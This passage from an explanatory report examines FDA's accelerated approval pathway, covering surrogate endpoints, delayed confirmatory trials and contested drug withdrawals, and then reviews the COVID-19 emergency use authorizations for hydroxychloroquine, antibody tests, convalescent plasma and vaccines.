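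The count also depends on what qualifies as a concern. The three later Duchenne drugs were among the 24, but HHS OIG left them out of its total, even though FDA approved one of them only after the company appealed a rejection.

### Which surrogates are good enough

Researchers consider the surrogates for cancer better established than most, but they still disagree about progression-free survival, the time before a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer drugs that the FDA approved early on this measure between 2013 and 2017 and later fully approved. A third had not been shown to lengthen life or improve its quality. Some of those drugs may still work, because trials often let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses, which hides part of any difference in survival. Progression-free survival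 also tracks overall survival more closely for some cancers and types of treatment than for others.

Some rare diseases have too few patients to test the surrogate itself. Fewer than 150 Americans are living with Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and muscles, so nobody could run the dozens of trials needed to establish how well knee strength predicts other outcomes. FDA refused full approval to a drug for the disease, suggested knee strength as a surrogate, and granted accelerated approval on that basis in September 2025.

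Kaltenboeck and colleagues want FDA to publish, before a confirmatory trial, how much it expects patients to improve for a given change in the surrogate, and to explain afterwards why a surrogate failed. A published prediction would make it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result. FDA would probably need new legal powers to do this, since it must keep much of what companies submit confidential. FDA set out its current approach in draft guidance in December 2024. It had still not made the guidance final in May 2026, when Anbil (2026) reviewed the policy in *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24*.

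### Failure as the price of early access

Supporters of accelerated approval expect some of the drugs to fail, because a standard strict enough to prevent every failure would also hold back drugs that work. In the worked example above, early approval was better than waiting even when almost a quarter of products were bad, as long as the regulator withdrew them promptly. Merck says the pathway made its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner, and the drug has greatly improved ten-year survival in advanced melanoma. Most of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues spoke to accepted some failures in exchange for earlier access. Many cited Avastin as a case where the system had worked, because FDA approved the drug on a promising sign and removed the breast cancer use when trials did not confirm the benefit.

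This is a good reason not to judge the pathway by its failures alone. It is a weaker defence of approvals like eteplirsen's, where FDA's own reviewers thought the evidence was insufficient at the time. It also depends on FDA removing the drugs that fail. Leber predicted in 1992 that there would always be political pressure against removal, and Meier, who supported the rule, called withdrawal "a step hard to take if the drug has been well received".

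## Confirmatory trials and the withdrawal of drugs that fail them

A company that receives accelerated approval agrees with FDA on a date for finishing its confirmatory trial. Cancer drugs typically receive regular approval or are withdrawn three or four years after accelerated approval. But a few trials have run five to twelve years late, and some drugs have stayed on sale for years after failing their trials.

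### Why trials run late

In 2009 FDA approved pralatrexate (Folotyn) for a rare group of lymphomas. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that when the agency revisited the drug in 2023, nobody had completed the required trials. No trial had been under way at the time of approval, and recruiting became harder as doctors made the drug part of standard care. The company had also failed to settle on a dose for the drug combination it had to test, and in 2019 the drug passed to another manufacturer. FDA and the new owner have agreed on a trial that should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

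Folotyn's recruitment problem is common, because patients have little reason to join a trial of a drug they can already get from a doctor. Standard care can also improve during a trial, and then few people will accept the older comparison treatment. Medical Economics reported that the HHS inspector general's office named advances in care and changes of ownership as common causes of delay.

The company also has little financial reason to hurry. HHS OIG's 2022 review, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, estimated that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials, an average of about $250 million a year per drug from public insurers alone. Completing a trial might not have raised this income much, even if the result was good, and could have ended it if the result was bad.

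Insurers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that they suspect some manufacturers of deliberately delaying bad news. Manufacturers replied that the vast majority of companies act in good faith. Several also doubted that more evidence would persuade insurers to pay for their drugs, which removes a good reason to finish a trial early. Some companies may lack the money. Richard Pazdur, who led FDA's work on cancer drugs, told a meeting covered by the Pink Sheet that the agency gets into trouble with poorly funded companies that want to "get their foot in the door" with one small study.

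Researchers who studied late trials concluded that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", according to HCPLive. FDA could threaten to withdraw a drug whose trial is late, but if the drug works, withdrawal would harm patients more than the company. The company can therefore guess that FDA will be reluctant to withdraw it.

Patients also tend to wait longer for confirmatory results on less effective drugs. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, confirmatory trials that showed a high clinical benefit took a median of 2.3 years to complete, compared with 3.9 years for the others. Large effects take less time to detect, and companies may also work harder on trials they expect to succeed, but this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

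### How many trials finish

The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined every accelerated approval that FDA's drug centre granted from 1992 to 2021, using FDA records as of May 2022. Of the 278 approvals, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, including four with trials between five and twelve years overdue. Most of the incomplete trials were not late, because FDA had approved many of the drugs recently. The count of late trials excludes those that had finished late, so it understates how often companies missed their dates.

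More recent figures cover cancer, which accounts for most accelerated approvals. FDA approves a drug separately for each use, so a cancer drug can lose one approval and keep others. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) tracks every cancer use that FDA approved this way through 2022. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers a group of approvals whose trials had more than five years to finish, and AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports what happened to that group. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) counts only approvals that relied on trials without a comparison group.

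| Study | Cancer uses counted | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46, approved 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 167, approved 1992–2022 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Du and colleagues | 161, approved 1992–2025 | 44% | 14% | 42% |

The last row has a much higher share of undecided cases, partly because it includes approvals granted as late as August 2025, whose trials had barely had time to produce results. The undecided cases in the first row are harder to excuse, since a median of 6.3 years had passed since approval.

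Failed drugs now seem to leave the market sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to withdraw a cancer use fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. AACR reports a similar fall, from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Part of that fall reflects missing cases, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to withdraw by 2024, so the average for that year left out the slowest withdrawals. Conversions to full approval became faster in the first analysis and slower in the second.

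### What FDA accepts as confirmation

FDA can convert an accelerated approval to a regular one without evidence that patients live longer or feel better. The ASCO Post reported that, of the 46 uses that Liu and colleagues followed for more than five years, 43% had shown either benefit in a confirmatory trial. According to Maestro Database (2024), another 41% had not, and the rest had no results yet. Only 20 uses had therefore shown a benefit, but FDA had converted 29, so it converted at least nine without such evidence.

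In a wider set of 48 conversions, 29 relied on surrogate measures. For example, a company might win early approval because its drug shrinks tumours, then win conversion because the drug delays their growth. The later trial adds evidence, since it is usually larger and has a comparison group. But if neither measure reliably predicts survival, it is still unclear whether the drug helps patients live longer, and the company no longer has a duty to find out.

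Some of the failures were partly predictable. Tibau and colleagues scored the trials behind each approval on a European scale of clinical benefit, using only what FDA could have known at the time. Approvals with low scores had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 14.3). If FDA had rejected drugs with low scores, it would have turned away many that it later fully approved. Of the 130 trials scored, 86 rated low, but only 31 approvals ended in withdrawal, so at least 55 of the low scorers went on to full approval.

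### Three contested withdrawals

Companies have appealed only three of FDA's proposals to withdraw an accelerated approval, and FDA won each time.

| Drug and use | Approved | Withdrawal proposed | Final decision | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin for breast cancer | February 2008 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 months |
| Makena for premature birth | 2011 | 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months |
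| Pepaxto for multiple myeloma | February 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 months |

In December 2007, FDA's cancer advisers voted 5 to 4 against approving Avastin (bevacizumab) for advanced breast cancer. In the main trial, adding it to chemotherapy had delayed tumour growth by a median of 5.5 months but had not significantly lengthened survival. FDA approved this use anyway, on condition that the manufacturer, Genentech, submit results from two trials already running. Both showed a statistically significant but much smaller delay in tumour growth, between 0.9 and 2.9 months depending on the chemotherapy.

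Pazdur (2010), in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*, suggested that the original trial's result may have been a "random high". Researchers had stopped that trial early, after 65% of the planned events, and trials that stop when the results look good tend to overstate the effect. Doctors attributed the deaths of about 1% of patients in the breast cancer trials to Avastin. Many patients and relatives had written to FDA to say the drug had helped. Pazdur accepted that some might be right but saw no way to identify in advance who would benefit.

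The advisers voted 12 to 1 for removal in July 2010, and FDA formally proposed it that December. Genentech asked for a hearing, which took place in June 2011. R&D World reported that the advisers voted again there, 6 to 0 for withdrawal. The commissioner ended the breast cancer approval in November. Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer, and California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer* reports that Medicare planned to keep paying for that use. The drug cost about $88,000 a year.

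FDA approved **Makena** (hydroxyprogesterone caproate), a hormone injection, in 2011 for pregnant women who had already had a premature birth. It is one of the three drugs whose approvals troubled the inspector general's staff. Fortune (2023) describes the original evidence as a small study suggesting fewer premature births. The larger confirmatory trial did not verify a benefit, and FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020.

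The manufacturer, Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing, as Genentech had, but it did not take place until October 2022. FDA's commissioner and chief scientist announced their decision six months later, two and a half years after the proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Makena stayed legally on sale throughout, although it can cause blood clots and depression and FDA's staff had concluded that there was no benefit to set against these risks. Fortune called it the first drug that FDA had forced off the market after an early approval, which is correct if one counts only drugs withdrawn entirely, since Avastin lost a single use.

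Most of the delay in withdrawing Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide) came before the formal procedure began, as the dates in FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) show. FDA approved the drug in February 2021 for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in patients who had already tried at least four treatments. The evidence came from 97 such patients, with no comparison group. Ten weeks after the approval, the manufacturer, Oncopeptides, sent FDA the first results of its confirmatory trial in 495 patients. The drug had not delayed the disease's progression, and median survival was about five months shorter among patients who took it than among those on the comparison drug.

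The estimated risk of death was 10% higher on Pepaxto, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 15% lower to 44% higher. The trial therefore couldn't establish that the drug shortened lives, but it showed no sign of a survival benefit either. FDA published a safety alert in July 2021. That October, Oncopeptides asked the agency to withdraw the approval, and FDA cancelled an advisory meeting planned for the following week. In January 2022 the company took back its request.

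Oncopeptides had by then reanalysed the trial. It reassessed 29 patients in the comparison group whose disease might have progressed but whose doctors had not confirmed it. This made the comparison drug look worse and gave Pepaxto a 1.9-month advantage, but it departed from the analysis plan the company had agreed with FDA. The advisers finally met in September 2022 and voted 14 to 2 that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. FDA did not propose withdrawal until July 2023.

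FDA then used, for the first time, the faster procedure that Congress had created in December 2022. Under this procedure, the company receives notice and an explanation, and it can meet the commissioner or a deputy and appeal in writing. The public can comment, and the company can ask for a meeting of advisers if they have not yet considered the matter. The official who decides must neither have taken part in the proposal nor report to anyone who did. Healthcare Purchasing News identifies the official in this case as Peter Marks, who ran FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products. Marks rejected a request to keep Pepaxto on the market during another study, but acknowledged that the decision might upset patients who had run out of approved options.

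The procedure took seven months, but 33 months passed between the failed result and the final decision. Targeted Oncology reported that Oncopeptides stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in October 2021, so probably few Americans took it during most of that time. The case was also an easy test of the new procedure because the company had no American sales left to protect.

### Tazverik and other voluntary withdrawals

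Most companies give up a failing approval themselves, usually after the FDA asks them to. Of the 31 cancer withdrawals that Tibau and colleagues studied, 12 were due to a lack of benefit and 10 to concerns about safety or effectiveness. In the other nine cases, the company had produced no confirmatory data.

Tazverik (tazemetostat) left the market because patients who took it in its confirmatory trial developed new blood cancers. FDA had approved it in 2020 for follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer, and for epithelioid sarcoma, a rare cancer of soft tissue. FDA already knew then that 1.7% of patients had developed a new blood cancer. In the confirmatory trial for lymphoma, all patients received two standard drugs plus either Tazverik or a placebo. According to FDA, 18 of the 318 patients who took Tazverik (5.7%) had developed new blood cancers by 6 March 2026, compared with none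 in the control group. Three of the 18 had died.

The trial's independent monitoring committee recommended that all participants stop taking Tazverik. On 9 March the manufacturer, Ipsen (2026), announced that it was withdrawing the drug immediately for all uses. The control group was essential to discovering the risk, because chemotherapy can also cause new blood cancers, and a doctor who saw one in a lymphoma patient could easily have blamed an earlier treatment. Long follow-up also mattered, because the earliest case appeared seven and a half months after treatment began, and most of the affected patients had taken the drug for one to three years.

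Ipsen withdrew Tazverik within days of the committee's advice, but six years after the drug was approved. Sarcoma patients also lost the drug, though the evidence was less direct for them. The trial had tested Tazverik in lymphoma patients alongside two other drugs, and the committee's advice was about that combination.

In 2024, Pfizer withdrew Oxbryta, a drug for sickle cell disease that FDA had approved five years earlier. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that later data showed more deaths among patients who took it, and more of the painful crises the disease causes.

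### Patients treated before withdrawal

*Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) used the electronic records of 4,342 patients to measure how often doctors prescribed three drugs for five cancer uses that the companies later withdrew. Between approval and withdrawal, 26% of the treatments that eligible patients started involved one of these drugs. Because the study covered only approvals that failed, it can't show how often accelerated approvals fail.

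Doctors responded to bad results before the formal withdrawal. The drugs made up 35.5% of new treatments before the negative trial appeared and 15.7% afterwards. If harm is proportional to use, a three-year delay in withdrawal after such a fall causes about as much harm as 16 months at the earlier level. The effective *D* in the formula above is therefore shorter than the legal delay. The response varied, and pembrolizumab for stomach cancer still accounted for 39% of new treatments among eligible patients between its negative results in June 2018 and the end of its approval in July 2021.

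*Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes a similar decline in a study of insured patients. The study covered four failed uses, two of which Parikh and colleagues had also examined. The withdrawals came between one and 47 months after the negative results. Use may have fallen because doctors read the trial results or because insurers refused to pay, and the records do not show which mattered more. Prescribing did not always fall to zero. One of the drugs, romidepsin, had failed in a mixed group of lymphomas but seemed to help patients with certain types.

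*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) gives a wider estimate, covering 90 cancer uses approved between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 Medicare patients received these drugs while the evidence was incomplete. Of these, 17% took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn, and 80% took one for a use that FDA later converted to regular approval. Only 45% of all the patients received a drug that trials have shown to lengthen life.

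Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gained these patients 76,000 years of life, or about five months each on average. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced more than two-thirds of the total. Most patients therefore gained little or no survival time, and the case for early access in this period depended heavily on a few very effective drugs. A stricter policy would have looked wise for most of the 90 uses but harmful for those three. The estimate leaves out quality of life, which some of the other drugs may have improved or worsened.

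### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, after the dispute over aducanumab. Besides creating the faster withdrawal procedure, the act lets FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. The act also required FDA to set up an internal council to oversee accelerated approval.

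By 2025 FDA had issued guidance on when a trial counts as under way. The company must set a completion date that is realistic for a diligent company, show progress towards it, and have started enrolling patients. FDA will make exceptions only in limited circumstances, and the company must justify them. Enrolling before approval addresses the recruitment problem, since patients cannot yet get the drug from their doctors. Most of the manufacturers Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed welcomed the change for this reason.

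Earlier approvals suggest that starting the confirmatory trial before approval could save years. FDA cancer data, reported by the Pink Sheet in 2022, showed that accelerated approvals converted to regular approval nearly two years sooner if the trial was already under way. Tibau and colleagues found a larger difference among drugs that were eventually withdrawn, which took a median of 3.8 years to leave the market if the trial had started before approval and 7.3 years if it had not. The early start may not explain all of these differences. Companies that begin sooner may have more money or be working on diseases with more patients, and requiring a poorly funded company to start its trial earlier would not improve its funding.

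The requirement is hardest on small companies that need an approval to raise money. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which makes the Barth syndrome drug approved on the basis of knee strength, had planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that came with the approval. The voucher entitles its holder to a faster FDA review of another drug. FDA approved the drug before the trial had started and gave Stealth until early 2026 to begin enrolment. That may have been the only practical choice for such a rare disease, but it recreates the situation the reform was meant to prevent.

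FDA had already become more willing to seek withdrawals before Congress acted. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then, most of them voluntary. The faster procedure may have given FDA more leverage in negotiations over voluntary withdrawals, because a company that expects to lose within months gains less by refusing. These counts can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of pressure that FDA was already applying.

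### When FDA leaves a failed drug on sale

A failed trial does not always mean that the drug doesn't work. The trial may have failed because patients switched between groups, as described above, because it was too small, or because it tested the drug in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, since those with advanced disease are hard to recruit. FDA has used its discretion to wait for more evidence in such cases, and most of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed found this acceptable when results were ambiguous.

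FDA granted Ocaliva (obeticholic acid) accelerated approval in 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that destroys the bile ducts in the liver. By 2024, confirmatory trials had failed to show that the drug reduced deaths or liver transplants. A comparison with untreated patients outside the trials had more favorable results, but it was weaker evidence because the two groups may have differed in ways that affected survival. Some patients on the drug had also suffered serious liver injuries. FDA's advisers voted that the data did not support full approval, and the agency refused to grant it.

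FDA nevertheless left Ocaliva on sale while it considered further data. In 2025 it identified more safety problems and asked the manufacturer, Intercept, to withdraw the drug, and Intercept did. The extra time gave patients and doctors a chance to comment and to prepare for losing the treatment. It also exposed more patients to a drug that had failed its trials and could injure the liver, which it was supposed to protect.

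FDA has even granted full approval after a failed trial. Children given Elevidys, the gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points for those given placebo. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Treated children did better on some other measures, including the time they took to stand up, but the trial was too small to support conclusions from these results. Parents and patient groups argued that such gains mattered, and FDA converted the accelerated approval to full approval for children who could still walk. It also gave accelerated approval for those who could not.

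After several patients treated with Elevidys died of liver failure, FDA skipped its withdrawal procedure and abruptly demanded that the manufacturer, Sarepta, stop shipping the drug. FDA had never clearly established that Elevidys has a benefit, but families campaigned to get the drug back, and the agency soon had to reverse its decision for patients who can walk.

Accelerated approvals, unlike European conditional ones, do not lapse, so Sarepta can still sell eteplirsen, its first Duchenne drug, ten years after approval without confirmatory data. In November 2025 the company published confirmatory results for two of its other, similar drugs. After 96 weeks, patients on these drugs did not climb stairs significantly better than patients on placebo. Sarepta plans to ask FDA for full approval.

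## Emergency use authorization

Accelerated approval relaxes what a trial has to measure but still requires well-controlled trials. In an emergency, FDA can authorize a product before anyone has completed such a trial, and it can revoke the authorization more easily than it can withdraw an approved drug. FDA issued hundreds of emergency use authorizations during the COVID-19 pandemic, including for a malaria drug that did not help COVID-19 patients and for vaccines that prevented most cases of the disease.

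### How section 564 works

The power to issue emergency use authorizations comes from section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*. First, a cabinet secretary determines that an emergency exists or could well arise. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) can make this determination for a disease outbreak, and the secretaries of defense and homeland security can make it for threats such as a chemical or biological attack. The HHS Secretary then declares that the emergency justifies authorizing a type of product. For COVID-19, the HHS Secretary made the determination on 4 February 2020 and the declaration for drugs and vaccines on 27 March.

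FDA, acting for the Secretary, must then make four findings about a particular product:

1. The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
2. It is "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective" against that disease.
3. The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

The second finding requires very little evidence. FDA must consider data from well-controlled trials only "if available", so laboratory results and data from a few treated patients can be enough.

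FDA must also attach conditions, as far as the emergency allows, to ensure that doctors and patients are told what is known and unknown about the product, that patients know they can refuse it, and that side effects are reported. FDA may also limit who distributes the product and who receives it. It may require data on whether the product works, but the law does not oblige it to.

An authorization lasts until the HHS Secretary terminates the declaration or FDA revokes it. FDA may revoke it if the emergency has passed, if the product no longer meets the four findings, or if revoking it is otherwise appropriate to protect public health or safety. The statute doesn't require the kind of hearing that kept Makena on sale for years, and it leaves these decisions to the agency's discretion, which makes them hard to challenge in court. After an authorization ends, patients already taking the product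 can continue if their doctor thinks it necessary.

### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020, the day after the declaration, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and the closely related chloroquine for patients hospitalized with COVID-19. The request came the same day from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a government agency that develops and buys medicines for emergencies. President Trump had promoted the drugs at a press briefing nine days earlier.

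FDA (2020) later set out the evidence it had relied on. The drugs had blocked the virus in laboratory cells. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients described better results than in an unspecified comparison group, and a French study of 20 patients found that hydroxychloroquine reduced the amount of virus compared with a non-randomized group. FDA acknowledged to doctors in its *Frequently Asked Questions on the Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for Chloroquine Phosphate* (2020) that nobody knew whether the drugs had caused the improvements.

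FDA restricted the drugs to patients who could not join a trial, and BARDA required doctors to report what happened to each patient. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million seven-day courses, but BARDA had received reports on only 1,763 patients. The share of missing reports is unknown because many courses may never have reached a patient. Almost a third of the reported patients had died, but without a comparison group, even complete reports could not have shown whether the drugs helped or harmed patients.

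RECOVERY, a British trial, randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several treatments. Within 28 days, 25.7% of the 1,542 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 on usual care. The estimated risk of death was 11% higher with the drug, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% lower to 26% higher, which made a worthwhile benefit unlikely. The investigators announced the result on 5 June. On 15 June, 79 days after granting the authorization, FDA revoked it at BARDA's request.

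FDA had grounds to revoke the chloroquine authorizations sooner. In a review dated 15 May, its pharmacologists reassessed laboratory studies that FDA had relied on in March. They found that the recommended dose would leave too little free drug in the lungs to stop the virus, and that a large enough dose would be too toxic. BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* also notes that more than six weeks passed between FDA's first safety concerns and the revocation.

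The authorization may have done little direct harm. By 6 May FDA had found 385 reports of side effects in people who took the drugs for COVID-19. Of these, 109 involved serious heart problems, and 25 of those patients died. But only five of the 385 reports mentioned drugs supplied under the authorization. Doctors could prescribe hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 both before the authorization and after its revocation, because FDA had approved it for malaria, lupus and arthritis.

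### Antibody tests

Antibody tests look for signs of past infection in the blood. Under a policy of 16 March 2020, FDA at first let a company sell one without authorization if the company validated the test itself, notified FDA and included a statement that FDA had not reviewed it. FDA intended only laboratories certified for complex testing to use these tests.

Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers of antibody tests had notified FDA, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws*. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) describes sellers whose other products included scar lotion and "male enhancement powder". The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests advertised as correctly clearing 97% of people without antibodies, but the true figure was close to 20%.

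Government scientists then began checking the tests. Of the first five kits they assessed, three should not have been on sale, MedTech Dive reported. In a population where 5% of people had antibodies, as few as 42.4% of positive results from these kits would be correct.

On 4 May, the FDA required manufacturers to apply for authorization and set minimum standards. A test had to detect antibodies in at least 90% of samples that contained them and give a negative result for at least 95% of those that did not.

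Even a test that met this standard could mislead an individual. Suppose 1,000 people take one and 50 have antibodies. The test detects 45 of the 50 but gives a false positive to about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the positive results are wrong. Researchers can correct for a known error rate when they estimate how far a virus has spread, but someone who tests positive can't tell whether their own result is correct. West and colleagues suggest confirming important results with a second test, as doctors do for HIV.

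By February 2021 FDA had removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on import alert, which lets officials stop their shipments at the border. These figures come from an editorial by Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, who led FDA's work on devices and tests, excerpted in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests*. *Laboratory-Based SARS-CoV-2 Receptor Binding Domain Serologic Assays Perform with Equivalent Sensitivity* reports that 259 manufacturers had been removed from the list by March 2021, but some had never applied for authorization or had stopped making the test, so removal did not always mean that a test had failed. FDA did not recall tests that companies had already sold.

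Shuren and Stenzel called the March policy flawed and wrote that, in hindsight, they would not have allowed the tests on the market without review. They noted that a similar policy had caused far fewer problems with tests for current infection. Few companies used it to sell those tests without review, and most of the companies that did sold products they had made themselves.

### Convalescent plasma

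Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and it contains their antibodies. When the FDA authorized it for hospital patients with COVID-19 on 23 August 2020, the agency announced that more than 70,000 people had already received it through an existing access programme. The RECOVERY trial had needed fewer than 5,000 patients to determine whether hydroxychloroquine worked. But the plasma programme had no untreated comparison group, so researchers could only compare patients who received plasma rich in antibodies with those who received weaker plasma.

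About 9% of COVID-19 patients given plasma with high antibody levels died within a week, compared with about 14% of those given plasma with low levels. FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, told reporters that plasma would save 35 of every 100 patients. The data suggested about five, because 35% was the relative reduction in deaths. Hahn corrected the statement, but BioPharma-Reporter's *FDA grants emergency authorization to COVID-19 convalescent plasma* (2020) reports that the correction did not satisfy many critics. Even the figure of five is valid only if the two groups were equally ill and the low-antibody plasma did no harm.

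FDA had put the authorization of convalescent plasma for COVID-19 on hold less than a week before issuing it. Three senior officials at the National Institutes of Health, including Anthony Fauci, had objected that there were no data from randomized trials, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Issues Emergency Use Authorization for Convalescent Plasma Treatment*. Trump accused the agency of waiting until after the November election. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb rejected the idea that the agency would speed up or slow down for political reasons and thought plasma was "probably beneficial", according to FDAnews' *FDA Issues EUA for Convalescent Plasma as COVID-19 Treatment*.

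The RECOVERY trial later compared convalescent plasma with usual care in more than 11,000 patients, and 24% of each group died. In February 2021 FDA restricted the authorization to antibody-rich plasma given early in the illness (RAPS, *FDA narrows convalescent plasma EUA*). In December 2021 it limited plasma to patients with weakened immune systems, a far smaller group than the original authorization covered, and three years later it licensed plasma for that group.

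### Vaccines

FDA set a much higher standard for vaccines. In guidance issued in 2020, it asked for large randomized trials that followed at least half of the volunteers for at least two months after their final dose. It chose two months because serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. For a full licence, FDA wanted about six months of follow-up.

Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000, and both vaccines prevented roughly 95% of symptomatic cases. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) dates Pfizer's authorization to 11 December 2020 and Moderna's to 18 December. Pfizer's vaccine received full approval the following August.

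The follow-up rule also made it practically impossible to authorize a vaccine before the November election. In August, the Financial Times had reported, according to BioPharma-Reporter, that Trump was considering pushing for early authorization of AstraZeneca's vaccine. The White House held up FDA's guidance on follow-up, but the agency published it in October. The rule seems to have caused little delay, because Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on 9 November and had enough safety data to apply on 20 November.

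Authorization still ended most of the long-term comparison between vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers, because within months the companies offered the vaccines to those who had received a placebo. A rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, was detected only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Product | Evidence FDA required at entry | Source of the decisive evidence | What FDA did next |
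|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | No set minimum | A British randomized trial | Revoked after 11 weeks |
| Antibody tests | The manufacturer's own validation | Government laboratories | Required authorization after 7 weeks |
| Convalescent plasma | No set minimum | Randomized trials | First narrowed after 5 months |
| Pfizer's vaccine | A large randomized trial and two months' median follow-up | The company's trial | Fully approved after 8 months |

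The vaccines were so effective that they might have done well under a looser test too, but the stricter test let FDA know how effective they were before millions of people received them. It also helped FDA resist pressure, because the agency had published its requirements before anyone knew the results, and relaxing them for one company would have been obvious. For hydroxychloroquine and plasma, FDA had only the "may be effective" standard, which gave it no clear point at which to refuse. The timing of both decisions is consistent with political pressure but doesn't prove it.

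The answers about whether the treatments worked all came from trials that continued during emergency use, not from data on the emergency use itself. American research on hydroxychloroquine also continued after the authorization, and one placebo-controlled trial had enrolled more than 400 of its planned 510 patients by June 2020. Restricting the drug to people who could not join a trial may have helped this research continue.

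The hydroxychloroquine authorization ended quickly partly because of luck. BARDA had no sales to protect and requested the revocation itself, whereas Oncopeptides spent two years defending Pepaxto after the drug's trial failed.

### The case for the early decisions

FDA's defence of its hydroxychloroquine decision is fairly strong. In March 2020 there was no approved treatment for COVID-19, and doctors knew the drug's side effects from decades of use. Several countries already recommended it. American doctors were prescribing it so widely that supplies were running short for lupus patients and for trials, and the authorization released stockpiled drugs. A small chance of benefit could justify a known and modest risk for a few weeks while trials ran. The defence is weakest on the dose, which FDA misjudged even though it already had the studies needed to find the error.

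Rick Bright, who had led BARDA, objected that some of the imported malaria drugs came from plants in India and Pakistan that FDA had not inspected, according to the Associated Press's *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020). FDA replied that it had tested samples of the drugs. Section 564 lets the agency relax manufacturing rules in an emergency.

FDA could cite two things in support of its antibody test policy: the urgent need to learn how far the virus had spread, and the restriction of the tests to expert laboratories. On 31 March, 113 members of Congress also urged the government to deploy the tests rapidly. But FDA could have asked for basic accuracy data without waiting for further research, and the officials responsible no longer defend the policy.

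The argument that regulators had to act without better evidence is weakest for convalescent plasma. By August 2020, the RECOVERY trial had shown that hospitals could run a large randomized trial during the pandemic. Plasma seemed reasonably safe, which supported using it but also made it suitable for a trial.

### How the COVID-19 authorizations are ending

The public health emergency expired in May 2023, but the authorizations continued because they depend on separate declarations. On 27 August 2025, FDA revoked the authorizations for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines and for plasma. It said safety concerns were not the reason for revoking the vaccine authorizations. Approved vaccines were available for people aged 65 and over and for high-risk people aged six months to 64, but the approvals did not cover healthy people under 65.

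On 29 June 2026 the HHS Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., determined that the remaining COVID-19 authorizations were no longer justified. He said this would reinforce confidence that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted", according to MyChesCo's *HHS Sets Timetable to End COVID Emergency Authorizations*. The authorizations for tests and other devices end on 26 December 2026. Manufacturers can generally keep distributing a device after that date if FDA has accepted their ordinary marketing application but not yet decided on it, according to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026).

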